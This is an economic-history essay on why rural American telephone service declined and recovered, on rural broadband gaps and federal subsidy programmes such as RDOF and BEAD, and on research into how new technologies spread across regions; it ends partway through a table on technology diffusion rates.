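One explanation for the decline in rural telephones is falling farm income. Farm prices collapsed after the First World War and again in the Depression. A farmer paying $15 a year for a telephone has to sell 15 bushels of wheat at a dollar each, or 30 if the price halves. Nebraska fits this explanation well. The share of its farms with telephones fell from 76 to 73 per cent in the 1920s and to 43 per cent by 1940, after years of drought and low prices. It recovered to 57 per cent by 1945, when wartime demand had raised farm incomes.

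The Depression can't be the whole cause of the loss of farm telephones, because more than a third of it came before 1930. Telephone ownership also fell more among farmers than among other users. Purple Motes' *early telephone business relatively stable* estimates that the total number of American telephones fell by about 19 per cent from 1930 to 1933. In 1940, the number of farms with a telephone was still 29 per cent below its 1930 level.

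The spread of electricity is harder to reconcile with the explanation that farmers were too poor to keep their telephones. Between 1930 and 1940 the share of farms with electric power rose from about 10 to 33 per cent, while the share with telephones fell from 34 to 25 per cent, even though electricity cost more to install. Some farmers may have dropped the telephone to pay for power. But they could also spread the cost of a power line over 25 years through an REA loan, and nobody offered them similar loans to rebuild telephone lines.

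When two telephone companies merged, the new company lost the second subscription from customers who had been paying for both, and it had to pay to join two sets of equipment. Mueller says the companies merged mainly to raise rates. The senator who introduced the 1921 law accepted that a single system might charge more. Mueller's cases are mostly from cities, however, so they help explain why charges might have risen but don't measure what farmers paid.

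Many mutual telephone companies kept poor accounts, let members fall behind on their bills, and employed few repair workers. By the Rural Electrification Administration's count, mutual systems and other telephone organisations peaked at about 60,000 in 1927, and the lines were already deteriorating. Ada Clarkson of Jennings County, Indiana, recalled that her father and his neighbours had cut the poles and strung the wire in 1916. When their company stopped operating, her family had no telephone "for a long time", Indiana Public Media reports.

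Rural electrification contributed to the decline of farm telephones. A typical farm line used one wire and completed its circuit through the ground, so it picked up a hum from nearby power lines. A second wire would have fixed this, but small telephone companies could not borrow the money to add one.

Census figures give this explanation some support. In Connecticut, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, where Bell had almost all the telephones in 1907, the share of farms with a telephone rose by 11 to 14 percentage points in the 1920s. In Iowa, Kansas and South Dakota, where independents had more than 80 per cent of telephones, the share fell by 2 to 6 points. The comparison is rough, because the independents included well-run companies as well as farmers using fence wire for their lines, and New England farms were close to towns and their markets.

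Decay and departures also reinforced each other. Suppose ten farms share a line that costs $100 a year to maintain, so each pays $10. If three leave, the other seven each pay about $14 and have fewer neighbours to call, which gives them a reason to leave too. The mechanism that Mueller thinks sped up the spread of telephones could also speed up their disappearance.

A farmer with a car could drive to see a neighbour or check prices in town, and the car also used up money that might have paid for a telephone. In *The Road to Autopia*, a federal inspector in the 1920s asks a farm woman why her family bought a car before indoor plumbing, and she replies, "You can't go to town in a bathtub." Her answer doesn't show that she would have kept a telephone if she had no car. Farms kept their cars after 1940 and telephones came back anyway, so the car was probably a serious rival only while cash was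 short.

On this evidence, farmers most likely gave up their telephones because their incomes were low and poor service gave them little reason to keep them. Rising charges and the spread of cars probably added to the loss, though it is hard to say how much. The causes are especially hard to separate in the South, which lost more than half its farm telephones, because the poorest farmers there also tended to have the thinnest networks.

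### The 1949 loans and Bell's opposition

Representative W. R. Poage of Texas proposed a rural telephone agency in 1944, modelled on the REA. Congress eventually gave the job to the REA instead. U.S. Congress' *To amend the Rural Electrification Act to provide for rural telephones* (1949), which became law on 28 October, made it national policy that "adequate telephone service be made generally available in rural areas".

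Bell and other private companies fought the bill and, according to Prairie Public's *Rural Telephone Administration* (2012), called it socialism. Industry witnesses told Congress that the loans were unnecessary, that the REA knew nothing about telephones, and that the government would pay for lines that duplicated existing ones. Lewis's *Early Last-Mile Telephones* (2026) adds that Bell worried about giving small companies and cooperatives a competitive edge. The main farm organisations supported the bill.

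The companies failed to defeat the law but won changes to it. Congress barred municipalities and other public bodies from borrowing, left regulation of the borrowers to state commissions, and gave existing telephone companies priority for loans for a year. Commercial telephone companies therefore took part from the start, which many power companies had not done.

The REA lent on generous terms, at 2 per cent interest for up to 35 years. By the end of June 1950 it had lent $3.4 million to connect 9,848 new subscribers and improve service for 6,989 others, or about $200 per subscriber. Repaying $200 on those terms costs about 67 cents a month, though subscribers also had to cover the running costs.

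The REA would finance only automatic dial exchanges with no more than eight households on a line, not repairs to the old lines. Borrowers had to plan for a whole territory instead of adding one profitable line at a time. Most farmers' companies were too small for a dial exchange, so they had to merge. In Iowa, 29 companies sent people to a first meeting in late 1949, 43 had joined a new cooperative by June 1950, and 67 eventually joined. A Colorado manager recalled that some users resisted because they would miss the informality of the shared line and have to pay more.

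Costs then fell. New electronic equipment let a wire that had served eight households carry up to 48. From the late 1950s crews ploughed cable into the ground, where ice and wind could not damage it. Total lending rose from $82 million in 1952 to nearly $700 million in 1960, when the REA had 705 telephone borrowers in 45 states. By mid-1966 unmet loan applications were twice that year's lending, and in 1971 Congress set up a separate Rural Telephone Bank to raise more money.

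### How much of the recovery came from the loans

Between 1940 and 1950 the number of farms with telephones rose by about 530,000, recovering more than half of the earlier loss, even though the government made its first rural telephone loan only in February 1950. In the North the share of farms with telephones had already returned to its 1920 level. This recovery is hard to reconcile with the REA's claim that farmers' systems were "just about finished" by the Second World War. It suggests that higher incomes and ordinary commercial investment could restore service in places that had once had it.

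Between 1950 and 1959 the share of farms with telephones rose from 38 to 65 per cent, largely because the country lost almost a third of its farms. The number of farms with telephones rose by only 17 per cent, to 2.4 million, which was still lower than in 1920. If there had been as many farms in 1959 as in 1950, that number would have been 45 per cent of the total. Farms without telephones were probably smaller and poorer, and so more likely to close.

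The South accounted for about nine tenths of the net increase in farms with telephones in the 1950s. The share of farms with a telephone rose from 8 to 34 per cent in Alabama, where a company in the town of Florala received the first loan, and from 7 to 27 per cent in Mississippi. Most of these farms had never had a telephone, even in 1920, whereas the North had mainly been regaining service it had lost.

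Mueller thinks that the loans were a weak substitute for the old competition, that rising incomes did more, and that without the independents the REA would have had few companies to lend to. Stenberg dates real progress to the 1949 law. The timing fits Mueller's account better in the North. The case for the loans is stronger in the South, where the share of farms with telephones rose much faster after 1950 and passed its 1920 level for the first time. But southern incomes were also rising and small farms were closing fast, so we can't tell from the census how much the loans added.

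According to Stenberg, more than three quarters of American farms had telephones by 1964, and by 1980 only the most remote areas lacked service. By the 1990s, rural households were as likely to have a telephone as households nationally.

### Why the number of users can mislead

In 1920, a larger share of farms than of all homes had telephones, and an observer might have wrongly concluded that the rural gap had closed. Using an S-curve with a fixed ceiling would have made this mistake more likely, because such a curve never falls.

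The ceiling in the logistic formula, K, can fall. If 39 per cent of farms have telephones but only 25 per cent can afford to maintain them, the term for remaining growth, 1 − a/K, becomes 1 − 39/25, or −0.56, and use falls towards 25 per cent. The ceiling for hybrid corn depended on land and prices, which changed slowly, while the ceiling for telephones also depended on yearly line repairs and on neighbours continuing to pay.

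The gap between regions can also narrow without the lagging region catching up. Between 1920 and 1940, the difference between North and South in the share of farms with telephones fell from 42 percentage points to 33, even though the South's share halved and the North's fell by less than a third. The North lost more percentage points because its share started much higher.

Counts of users also don't measure the quality of service. North Dakota Studies' *Telephone* reports that in 1950 the state's farm telephones had poor service and many had no long-distance connection. Companies that switched to dial reported that subscribers who had made fewer than two calls a day now made up to ten. Before it got an REA loan, one rural system in Virginia built for about 100 telephones was serving nearly 700 subscribers through a single switchboard, and more than 70 per cent of their calls never went through.

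## Broadband in rural areas since the late 1990s

Rural American homes adopted the early internet almost as readily as urban ones because they could connect over the telephone lines they already had. In August 2000, 38.9 per cent of rural households had internet access at home, compared with 41.5 per cent of all households, according to *Falling Through the Net*, a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

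Broadband, an always-on connection much faster than dial-up, opened a wider gap between urban and rural areas. Copper telephone wires could carry it only a few miles from the exchange, cable television companies had mostly wired towns, and optical fibre needed a new line to every house. In 2000, 12.2 per cent of online households in central cities had broadband, compared with 7.3 per cent in rural areas.

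### The gap in availability

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, counts the people who could buy a fixed connection at a benchmark speed. A 100/20 connection receives data at 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and sends it at 20 Mbps. The FCC raised its benchmark in 2015 and again in 2024.

The Verge Today's *More than 30 million US residents lack access to high-speed broadband* gives the FCC's figures for the 25/3 benchmark, and an earlier article from the same outlet gives the 2011 figures. The 2022 figures come from Converge Digest's *FCC increases broadband speed benchmark to 100/20 Mbps*. The urban column is an estimate, calculated by subtracting rural residents, about a fifth of the population, from the national total.

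| Date of data | Benchmark (Mbps) | Rural residents without service | All residents without service | Urban residents without service (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 4/1 | 24% | 6% | 2% |
| December 2014 | 25/3 | 39% | 10% | 4% |
| December 2022 | 100/20 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| June 2025 | 100/20 | about 12% (estimate) | 3.1% | 1% |

The rural figure for 2025 is also an estimate. Rural residents made up about three quarters of the people without service in 2022. The FCC (2026) reports that the share of rural Americans without service then fell by over 44 per cent in two years, while the total number of Americans without it fell by about 43 per cent. Rural residents therefore probably still make up about three quarters of the 10.6 million people without service.

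The rural gap shrank as companies built lines, but it widened when the FCC raised its broadband standard. A farmhouse with the same 10 Mbps connection counted as served in 2011 and unserved in 2015. Rural electrification had no real equivalent to this change, since a farm with power in 1940 still counted as electrified in 1955. Any forecast that treats rural broadband as one S-curve with a fixed ceiling will therefore be unreliable.

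The older figures for rural areas may also be too high. Until 2022 the FCC collected coverage data by census block, which could overstate service, according to *Broadband Deployment* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The FCC now collects data on individual buildings, but providers still report their own coverage, and some of the programme participants and other stakeholders GAO interviewed called the process for challenging errors burdensome and unclear.

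All these figures exclude satellites. With satellites included, the FCC finds 100/20 service nearly universal in rural areas, but subscribers often get slower speeds. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, delivered 100/20 speeds only 44.7 per cent of the time, according to an analysis by the speed-testing company Ookla cited in Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026). Performance is improving quickly in some places, such as Nebraska, where the share of Starlink users who reached those speeds rose from 32 to 58 per cent during 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla*.

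Fibre was available at 21 per cent of rural locations in 2021 and 45 per cent by mid-2025, according to ISE Magazine's *Speed Gains Surge as Rural Build Costs Climb*.

### The gap in subscription

The rural gap in household subscription is smaller than the gap in availability and has a different cause. Pew Research Center surveys found that 35 per cent of rural adults had broadband at home in 2007, compared with 51 per cent of all adults. By 2021 the shares were 72 and 77 per cent. Pew counts whatever people describe as a high-speed home connection, which includes services slower than the FCC's benchmark.

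National broadband subscription has hardly changed in recent years, even though the number of people who could not buy 100/20 Mbps service fell by more than half between the end of 2022 and mid-2025. About 78 per cent of adults lived in a home with broadband in 2025, according to CircleID's *Who Uses the Internet?*. Pew changed how it contacts people in 2023, so small differences from earlier years mean little, but a large rise would still have shown up.

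Income matters much more than location for home broadband. Briefly's *Youngest, poorest Americans most likely not to have home internet* reports that in 2025 only 54 per cent of people in Pew Research Center's lowest income group had home broadband, compared with 94 per cent of people in households with six-figure incomes. That 40-point gap is eight times the rural gap of 2021. Many people without home broadband still go online by phone, and Pew found that 97 per cent of adults used the internet in 2026.

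The FCC found in its 2024 report that almost 68 per cent of households that could get a 100 Mbps service subscribed to one at the end of 2022. If that rate is the same in rural and urban areas, about 60 per cent of rural households and 67 per cent of urban ones subscribe at that speed. Building lines to every remaining rural home would then raise rural subscription by about 8 points. About 32 per cent of rural households would still be able to subscribe but choose not to, roughly the same share as in cities.

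Other rich countries have also nearly closed the gap in internet use between urban and rural areas. The urban rate is about 1.1 times the rural rate in high-income countries and 2.6 times in Africa, according to *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

### Why homes go without

Where rural broadband is unavailable, it is mostly because there are few customers per mile. Midwest Energy & Communications, a Michigan electric cooperative, won $60 million in federal money to bury 2,726 miles of fibre (Clark, 2026, *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved*). That is about $22,000 a mile before the cooperative's own contribution. The grant would come to $440 per customer with 50 customers per mile, and more than $7,000 with three, the average on farm power lines in 1925.

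Terrain adds to the cost. Rock makes it difficult to bury cable, hills block wireless signals, and heavy tree cover blocks satellite signals. GAO describes an Alaskan project that will cost $47 million and directly connect 34 locations. About $40 million of that pays for an undersea cable, which will also improve service for about 4,000 people along the coast.

Where broadband is available, price, skills and interest affect whether people subscribe. NTIA asked offline households their main reason for not being online. Of an estimated 24 million, 58 per cent said they had no need or interest, according to RCR Wireless. Another 18 per cent, or about 4 million households, said service cost too much. The rest gave other reasons, such as lacking a suitable device or local service. People who said they had no need were typically around 60 and white, and had no education beyond school.

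In NTIA's survey, lack of interest is the leading reason households are offline and price is the next, but a single main reason may not fully explain a household's choice. A retired farmer who has never used a computer may say he has no need for the internet when he means that he doesn't know what he would do with it. Another household may be interested, but not enough to pay $60 a month. When NTIA asked offline households what they would pay, the average was about $10 a month. Three in four would not pay anything, according to Telecompetitor's *Three in Four Households Without Home Internet Would Not Pay for It*.

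Lower prices would therefore lead some households to subscribe, but probably only a minority. The survey covers urban and rural households together, so it can't show whether rural households are less interested. The FCC's older reports list digital literacy among the causes, along with cost and privacy concerns, according to Speed Matters' *FCC*.

Broadband costs poorer households a larger share of their income. Subscribers in the lowest tenth of household income spent an average of 7.7 per cent of their income on it, while those at the 90th percentile spent 0.61 per cent, according to the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, which draws on the FCC's 2024 report.

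### What the universal service funds bought

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 extended the goal of universal telephone service to advanced communications. The FCC collects money for its Universal Service Fund from telephone companies, which pass the charge on to their customers. The fund's largest programme, High Cost, pays companies to build and run networks in areas that are expensive to serve.

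The FCC later moved to reverse auctions, in which companies bid the lowest subsidy they would accept to serve an area. The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF) auction of 2020 awarded $9.2 billion over ten years to serve about 5.2 million homes and businesses. GAO found that bidders then defaulted on about 38 per cent of both the money and the locations. Other programmes generally avoid areas that already have a funded provider, so places where the winner defaulted will probably get service later than planned.

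Wallsten (2026), in *Already Being Built*, compared places that got subsidies with similar places that did not. For the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF), the comparison areas were mostly those where the winning bidder withdrew or was rejected. Wallsten measured how many locations could buy 100/20 Mbps service by December 2025 and how much sooner subsidised locations could buy it.

| Programme | Rise in availability, subsidised areas (points) | Rise, comparison areas (points) | Rise due to the subsidy (points) | Average time gained per location | Public cost per location for each year gained |
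|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDOF, 2020 auction | 49 | 30 | 17 | 0.32 years | $1,900 |
| Connect America Fund, 2018 auction | 35 | 24 | 10 | 0.56 years | $2,080 or more |
| Enhanced A-CAM, 2023 | 8 | 7 | none | none | – |
| Capital Projects Fund, from 2022 | 55 | 51 | 3.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 years (projected) | $7,100 to $11,600 |
| Wisconsin state grants, 2022–2023 | 81 | 39 | 43 | 0.97 years | $2,850 |

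Wallsten compares areas within matched groups and weights the groups by their subsidised locations, so the rise due to the subsidy cannot be found by simple subtraction.

Of every 100 locations in Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF) areas, 21 already had service in mid-2022, 49 gained it by the end of 2025, and 30 still had none. Wallsten attributes 17 of the 49 gains to the subsidy and concludes that the programmes "mostly paid for service that was coming anyway".

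That conclusion may be too harsh, since comparison areas that got service without RDOF could have had money from another federal or state programme. Enhanced A-CAM also goes mostly to companies that already offered service. The FCC estimated that only about 500,000 of the programme's 2.8 million locations lacked service. The companies have until 2028 to build.

New York is an exception. Its grants of 2016 to 2018 barely changed how many places could buy 100/20 service, but they brought fibre, a better technology, sooner. Places that won grants were 42 points ahead on fibre in 2021 and 32 points ahead in 2025.

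Most of these programmes shortened the delay at the start of the S-curve by a few months. It is too early to know whether they also raised the final level of adoption, which depends on whether the 30% of RDOF locations still without service eventually get it.

### The $42.45 billion programme

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) in the infrastructure law of November 2021 and gave it $42.45 billion to reach everyone the earlier programmes had missed. Each state had to list every address without adequate service, let companies and local governments dispute the list, choose providers, and send its plan to NTIA for approval.

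Distributing the money took a long time. NTIA told states how much each would get in June 2023, and it had approved three states' final plans by January 2025. The new administration then reviewed the programme, and in June 2025 NTIA withdrew those approvals and told every state to start choosing providers again. It also dropped the preference for fibre and made cost the main test for competing bids.

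Michigan had already run a full round with 392 applications when the rules changed. GAO found that two of the three states with approved plans waited about 11 months longer for their new approval, and that the third waited more than a year.

NTIA approved the last of the 56 state and territory BEAD plans, for Illinois, in August 2026. The plans cover 3.79 million locations at a cost of $18.19 billion, according to *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend* (Neenan, 2026). Fibre will reach 63 per cent of these locations and satellite 22 per cent, and most of the rest will get wireless service from towers.

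Cheaper technology does save money. Clark reports that Michigan awarded about $36 million for satellite service to 12 per cent of its 197,964 locations, or roughly $1,500 per location. The other awards average about $5,100 per location. NTIA estimates that the states' revised plans will cost about $21 billion less than their original ones.

The public benefit of the grants is more doubtful for satellites. Starlink already sold service almost everywhere before BEAD, so customers at most of the roughly 800,000 satellite locations could have bought it without a grant. Michigan's grants do pay for a commitment to provide service until 2040. Some members of Congress and research groups worry that satellite and wireless networks won't be able to meet future needs such as precision agriculture, in which farm machines exchange large amounts of data about each part of a field. But Congress might never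 have paid enough to build fibre to the most remote farms.

The delay may also have reduced the saving. Maryland's broadband director said in November 2026 that construction costs had risen 40 per cent since June 2025, and 70 per cent in some cases (Saxena, 2026, *In Maryland and Minnesota, a Cheaper BEAD is Costing More*). That is one official's estimate, and costs would also have risen for projects already under way, but a contract signed in early 2025 would have locked in some of the old prices.

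In California, BEAD will pay an average of $5,234 per location and providers will add $3,178, even though more than a quarter of locations will get satellite service, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026).

### What companies had built by late 2026

BEAD had built very little by late 2026. States released the first money to providers in February. Michigan signed contracts with 17 of its 29 chosen organisations in August and expected construction to start in September. Arkansas made its first payment in October, for a fibre project covering more than 13,700 homes and businesses in 25 counties (Krishnan, 2026, *Arkansas Makes First BEAD Disbursement as Broadband Projects Move Into Implementation*).

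Providers generally have four years to finish, which means 2030 or later. Researchers estimated in September that about 1 million eligible locations still had no provider (Neenan, 2026, *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*). In November, NTIA sent states lists of locations for another round, and states had about three months to settle disputes over them (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). As of July, NTIA had not told states how they could use the $21 billion left over.

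BEAD took about as long to sign its first contracts as the Rural Electrification Administration's borrowers took to connect over 956,000 farms. Smaller broadband programmes have also been slow. NTIA's Broadband Infrastructure Program made its awards in early 2022. By May 2026, companies had finished 27,900 of its 138,600 locations, and 4,600 of the 165,000 locations in NTIA's programme for tribal lands.

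The FCC (2026) reports that more than 2 million locations gained 100/20 Mbps service in 2025 alone, before any provider had received BEAD money. Private investment and older subsidies produced these gains, so BEAD's contribution to any further narrowing of the gap will be hard to isolate.

### The subsidy that ended in 2024

BEAD pays for lines, while the Affordable Connectivity Program, which began at the end of 2021, helped low-income households pay for internet service. The program took up to $30 a month off their bills, or up to $75 on tribal lands, and about 23 million households had enrolled by early 2024. Congress did not renew its $14.2 billion budget. The FCC stopped taking applications in February 2024, and the last full discounts came in April.

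The $30 monthly discount was about enough for some of the households NTIA surveyed, since it would have cut a $40 plan to $10 a month, the average price offline households wanted to pay. Households unwilling to pay anything could have benefited only if the discount covered their whole bill.

There is little evidence of what happened after the subsidy ended. Subscription in Pew's lowest income group was 57 per cent in both 2023 and 2024 and 54 per cent in 2025. The drop is consistent with a loss of subscribers but could also be chance in a sample that size. Ookla found that the gap between urban and rural users' speeds widened in 32 states in 2024, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Report* mentions the end of the subsidy as a likely factor. In Washington state, 68 per cent of urban users got 100/20 Mbps speeds, compared with 31 per cent of rural users. The gap later narrowed in 43 states, even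 though there was no new subsidy. Speed tests can't settle the question, because a household that cancels its service stops appearing in them.

The FCC covered price and adoption in its 2024 broadband review but left them out of its 2026 review, on the ground that the law concerns only deployment. Commissioner Anna Gomez, its only Democrat, objected that a network is of little value to people who can't afford it.

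### Norway's staged rollout

Broadband's economic effects are hard to measure because companies build first where business is already good. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) addresses this problem by studying a Norwegian public programme. The government wanted broadband everywhere at a similar price, but limited funding meant access points reached different municipalities in different years during the 2000s.

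The three economists compared workers and firms in places that got broadband earlier with those in places still waiting for it, and used survey data on which firms had adopted it. Because firms did not control when access points arrived, the economists could use that timing to separate the effect of broadband from the characteristics of firms that sign up early.

Broadband benefited skilled workers and hurt unskilled workers. A rise of 10 percentage points in a municipality's broadband availability raised skilled workers' wages by about 0.2 per cent. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would raise them by about 2 per cent. Inside firms, broadband made skilled workers more productive and unskilled workers less productive. Akerman and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this is because broadband helps people who analyse problems and make decisions, and replaces some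 of the routine work that others did.

The study is strong evidence about firms, but it doesn't measure the effects of faster household connections used for films and shopping, and most of the rural subsidy debate is about households. It was also done in a rich country with a well-educated workforce.

### Effects on rural American counties

American studies have weaker designs and find modest effects. *Broadband and Local Growth* (Kolko, 2012) finds that employment grew faster between 1999 and 2006 where more broadband providers arrived, especially in thinly populated areas and in industries that rely on information technology. Growing places also attract providers, so Kolko used the slope of the land to test whether broadband caused the growth. Lines are expensive to build on steep land, so if flat places with more broadband grew faster, broadband was probably the cause. The results gave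 some support to this, but Kolko does not call them definitive.

Residents gained little from broadband. Population grew along with jobs, and average wages, the share of working-age adults in work, and the share of people working from home did not rise. Lewis and Severnini found a similar result for electricity, which changed where people lived far more than what they earned.

Whitacre, Gallardo and Strover (2014), in *Broadband's Contribution to Economic Growth in Rural Areas*, matched rural counties that had similar incomes, education and other characteristics but different levels of broadband. Incomes grew faster between 2001 and 2010 in counties where many households subscribed, and unemployment rose less. Counties with low subscription lost firms and jobs. Broadband availability on its own made little difference.

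Higher broadband subscription may not have caused the growth associated with it, because matching can only account for measured characteristics. A county whose people are optimistic or well organised might have both more subscribers and more growth. But the same bias would tend to make availability look beneficial too, and it didn't, which is a reason to take the difference between subscription and availability seriously.

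### Why a connected area can gain little

The Norwegian result suggests that a place's gain from broadband depends on its share of graduates. Suppose broadband raises the output of graduates by 2 per cent and lowers that of everyone else by 0.5 per cent (the second figure is invented for the example). A town where 40 per cent of workers are graduates gains 0.5 per cent. A rural district with the same cable and take-up, but where only 15 per cent are graduates, loses slightly more than 0.1 per cent. Rural areas generally have fewer graduates, and some of the people who could gain most from a connection move away.

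Studies of broadband's arrival in the early 2000s probably overstate what it would do for a remote area in 2028, because companies served the most promising rural areas first. Newer upgrades also bring smaller gains. Moving from a telephone modem to broadband made new kinds of work possible, while moving from 25 to 100 Mbps mostly lets more people in a household use the connection at once.

Local firms also need a productive use for broadband. To sell online, a shop needs goods that people elsewhere want and someone to run the website, while broadband lets its local customers buy from distant sellers.

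The remaining gap in availability has little effect on the national economy. If 12 per cent of rural residents lack 100/20 service and a fifth of Americans are rural, the gap affects about 2.4 per cent of the population. Even if connecting them raised their output by 2 per cent, the full gain for skilled workers in Norway, national output would rise by only about 0.05 per cent. Many more households could subscribe but don't, though most of them say they have no use for broadband.

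## Computer-era technologies and income gaps between American regions

For about a century, incomes in poorer American states were catching up with those in richer ones. This convergence slowed sharply after about 1980, as computers and then the internet spread through American workplaces. Economists disagree about how much the new technologies contributed to the slowdown.

Ganong and Shoag (2017), in *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?*, estimated that state incomes converged at 1.8 per cent a year from 1880 to 1980, a rate that halves the gap between a poor state and a rich one in just under 40 years. Giannone (2017), in *Skill-Biased Technical Change and Regional Convergence*, found that wages in different cities stopped converging after 1980. Brown and Beckemeyer (2026) provide the newest figures, which are for counties, in *Catching Up or Falling Behind?*, a Federal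 Reserve Bank of Kansas City article.

| | Earlier rate per year | Later rate per year | Years to halve a gap, earlier | Years to halve a gap, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, states | 1.8% (1880–1980) | under 0.9% (1990–2010) | 39 | over 77 |
| Wages, cities | 1.4% (1940–1980) | 0% (1980–2010) | 50 | never |
| Income per person, all counties | 1.5% (1970–1990) | 1.1% (2010–2023) | 46 | 63 |
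| Income per person, rural counties | 2.6% (1970–1990) | 1.1% (2010–2023) | 27 | 63 |

Brown and Beckemeyer's county rates differ somewhat from the others because they adjust for each county's state, education, age mix and industries. They measure how fast a county approaches the income that those characteristics predict. Without the adjustments, rural income per person rose from 82 per cent of urban income in 1970 to 90 per cent in 2023, though the inflation-adjusted gap changed little, from $4,500 to $4,700.

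Brown and Beckemeyer link the earlier rural gains to suburbs and factories. The factories moved to the countryside for cheaper labour until the mid-1990s and later shed jobs. Since 2010, rural counties have no longer been catching up faster than urban ones.

### Whose incomes drew apart

Poorer places can grow faster on average while incomes move further apart. Suppose two towns have an income of $20,000 per person and two have $40,000. Income stays the same in one town of each pair, but rises to $44,000 in the other poor town and to $60,000 in the other rich town. Average income has grown by 60% in the poor towns and 25% in the rich ones, but the gap between the poorest and richest towns has doubled from $20,000 to $40,000.

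Gaubert, Kline and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in US Spatial Inequality*, find that gaps in income per person have widened between US states since the mid-1990s and between counties since 1975. Taxes and government transfers offset much of the widening between states, and these gaps after taxes and transfers were about the same in 2019 as in 1970.

Rinz and Voorheis (2023), in *Re-examining Regional Income Convergence*, calculate that the top 1 per cent of incomes alone account for more than half of the income divergence between states since 1969. Poverty rates, however, converged across counties over recent decades, partly because poverty fell in the poorest counties and partly because it rose in counties where it had been lower.

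### Housing, skills and computers

Ganong and Shoag blame housing costs. People used to move from poor states to rich ones, which held wages down where they arrived and raised them where they left. As an example, they compare pay in the New York area with pay in the Deep South.

| How much more New York paid | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 38% | 46% |
| Lawyers, after housing costs | 39% | 39% |
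| Janitors | 84% | 28% |
| Janitors, after housing costs | 70% | −7% |

Housing in New York took 52 per cent of a janitor's income in 2010 and 21 per cent of a lawyer's, so a janitor who moved there would have ended up poorer. Janitors stopped moving to New York, while lawyers continued to. Ganong and Shoag think land-use rules drove up housing prices. To test this, they counted state court decisions that mention land use, and found that income convergence slowed after 1985 only in states whose courts had already heard many such cases around 1965.

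Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, dispute the role of land-use rules. If rules or geography held back building in some cities, rising incomes there should push prices up more and add fewer homes than elsewhere. From 2000 to 2020, the same rise in income brought the same growth in prices, homes and population, whether or not economists had classed a city as hard to build in. The result also holds in data going back to 1980. This weakens the case that land-use rules stopped convergence, but whatever the cause, housing in rich places is still expensive for workers such as janitors.

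Giannone puts more weight on skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for skilled workers more than for others. Skilled workers' wages had once been converging across cities. In Giannone's model, this change accounts for about 80 per cent of the decline in that convergence.

In *Urban-Biased Growth*, Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh find that pay rises with a city's density, and that this relationship has nearly doubled in strength since 1980. They trace the whole change to large business-services firms that use a lot of information technology (IT). Large firms gain more from cheaper computing than small ones do, and these large firms are mostly in dense cities. They estimate that falling IT prices explain about 75 per cent of the change.

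The 80 and 75 per cent figures describe different things, and each comes from a model built around the mechanism it measures, so they should not be added together or treated as alternatives. The housing and technology accounts also fit together quite well. Computers may have raised pay for graduates in dense cities, while housing costs kept other workers from moving there to share in it. The technology accounts, however, better explain why incomes diverged mostly at the top.

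### Tracing new technologies through patents and job ads

Technology can widen regional gaps in this way only if the jobs it creates stay in a few places for a long time. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) measured whether this happened for hundreds of technologies.

They collected the two-word phrases in about three million American patents filed between 1976 and 2014. They dropped phrases already in use before 1970 and phrases from patents that few later patents cited. They then looked up the remaining phrases on Wikipedia to separate technologies ("fingerprint sensor") from newly noticed problems ("greenhouse gases") and management terms ("performance metrics"). This left 1,286 technologies. They dated each technology's emergence to the year when the number of patents mentioning it began several years of rapid growth.

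To find out which new technologies mattered to business, Kalyani and colleagues searched the transcripts of 321,373 earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors. Only 276 technologies came up in more than 100 calls, and these account for about 77 per cent of the job ads that mention any of the new technologies.

A technology's pioneer locations are the metropolitan areas that together produced at least half of its early patents. For machine learning, which emerged in 1994 by this measure, they are New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco. Across the 276 technologies, Silicon Valley makes up 28.7 per cent of all pioneer locations, and New York, Boston, Washington and Philadelphia together make up 27.6 per cent. These shares are the basis for the headline finding that 56 per cent of the most important technologies came from two areas.

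Finally, Kalyani and colleagues searched roughly 200 million online job ads from 2010 to 2019, of which 51 million mentioned at least one of the technologies. For each of 917 urban areas, they divided the area's share of the ads for a technology by its share of all ads. An area with 10 per cent of the smartphone ads and 2 per cent of all ads scores 5, and an area with equal shares scores 1. They measured a technology's concentration by how widely its scores vary across areas, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The measure is zero when every area scores 1.

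The job ads spread out slowly. Pioneer locations kept an advantage in low-skill jobs for about 31 years and in high-skill jobs for about 45, and their advantage in research, development and production jobs showed no measurable decline. The jobs also stayed skilled. In a technology's first year, 57 per cent of its ads were for work that typically needs a degree. Thirty years later the share was still 50 per cent, when about 30 per cent of Americans had a degree.

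### What lies behind the 50-year figure

Kalyani and colleagues conclude that jobs in a new technology take around 50 years to spread fully. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has since used this figure for jobs as a benchmark for the spread of AI.

The estimate that a technology's regional concentration takes 50 years to disappear is partly an extrapolation. Kalyani and colleagues had ten years of job ads, so they observed each technology for a decade at most and built up a longer history by comparing technologies of different ages. They had little data on technologies older than 30 years, so they treated them all as 30 years old. Over those 30 years, concentration fell by a little more than a third. They then extended a straight line until it reached zero, which they describe as "considerably out of sample".

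The answer also depends on which trend line they extend. The last column below uses a less demanding endpoint, the year in which a technology's job ads would be as evenly spread as college graduates, who score 2.90.

| | Concentration at the start | Fall per year | Years to zero | Years to match graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 276 most important technologies, compared across ages | 5.58 | 0.068 | 82 | 39 |
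| All technologies, each followed over time | about 8.3 | 0.153 | 54 | 35 |

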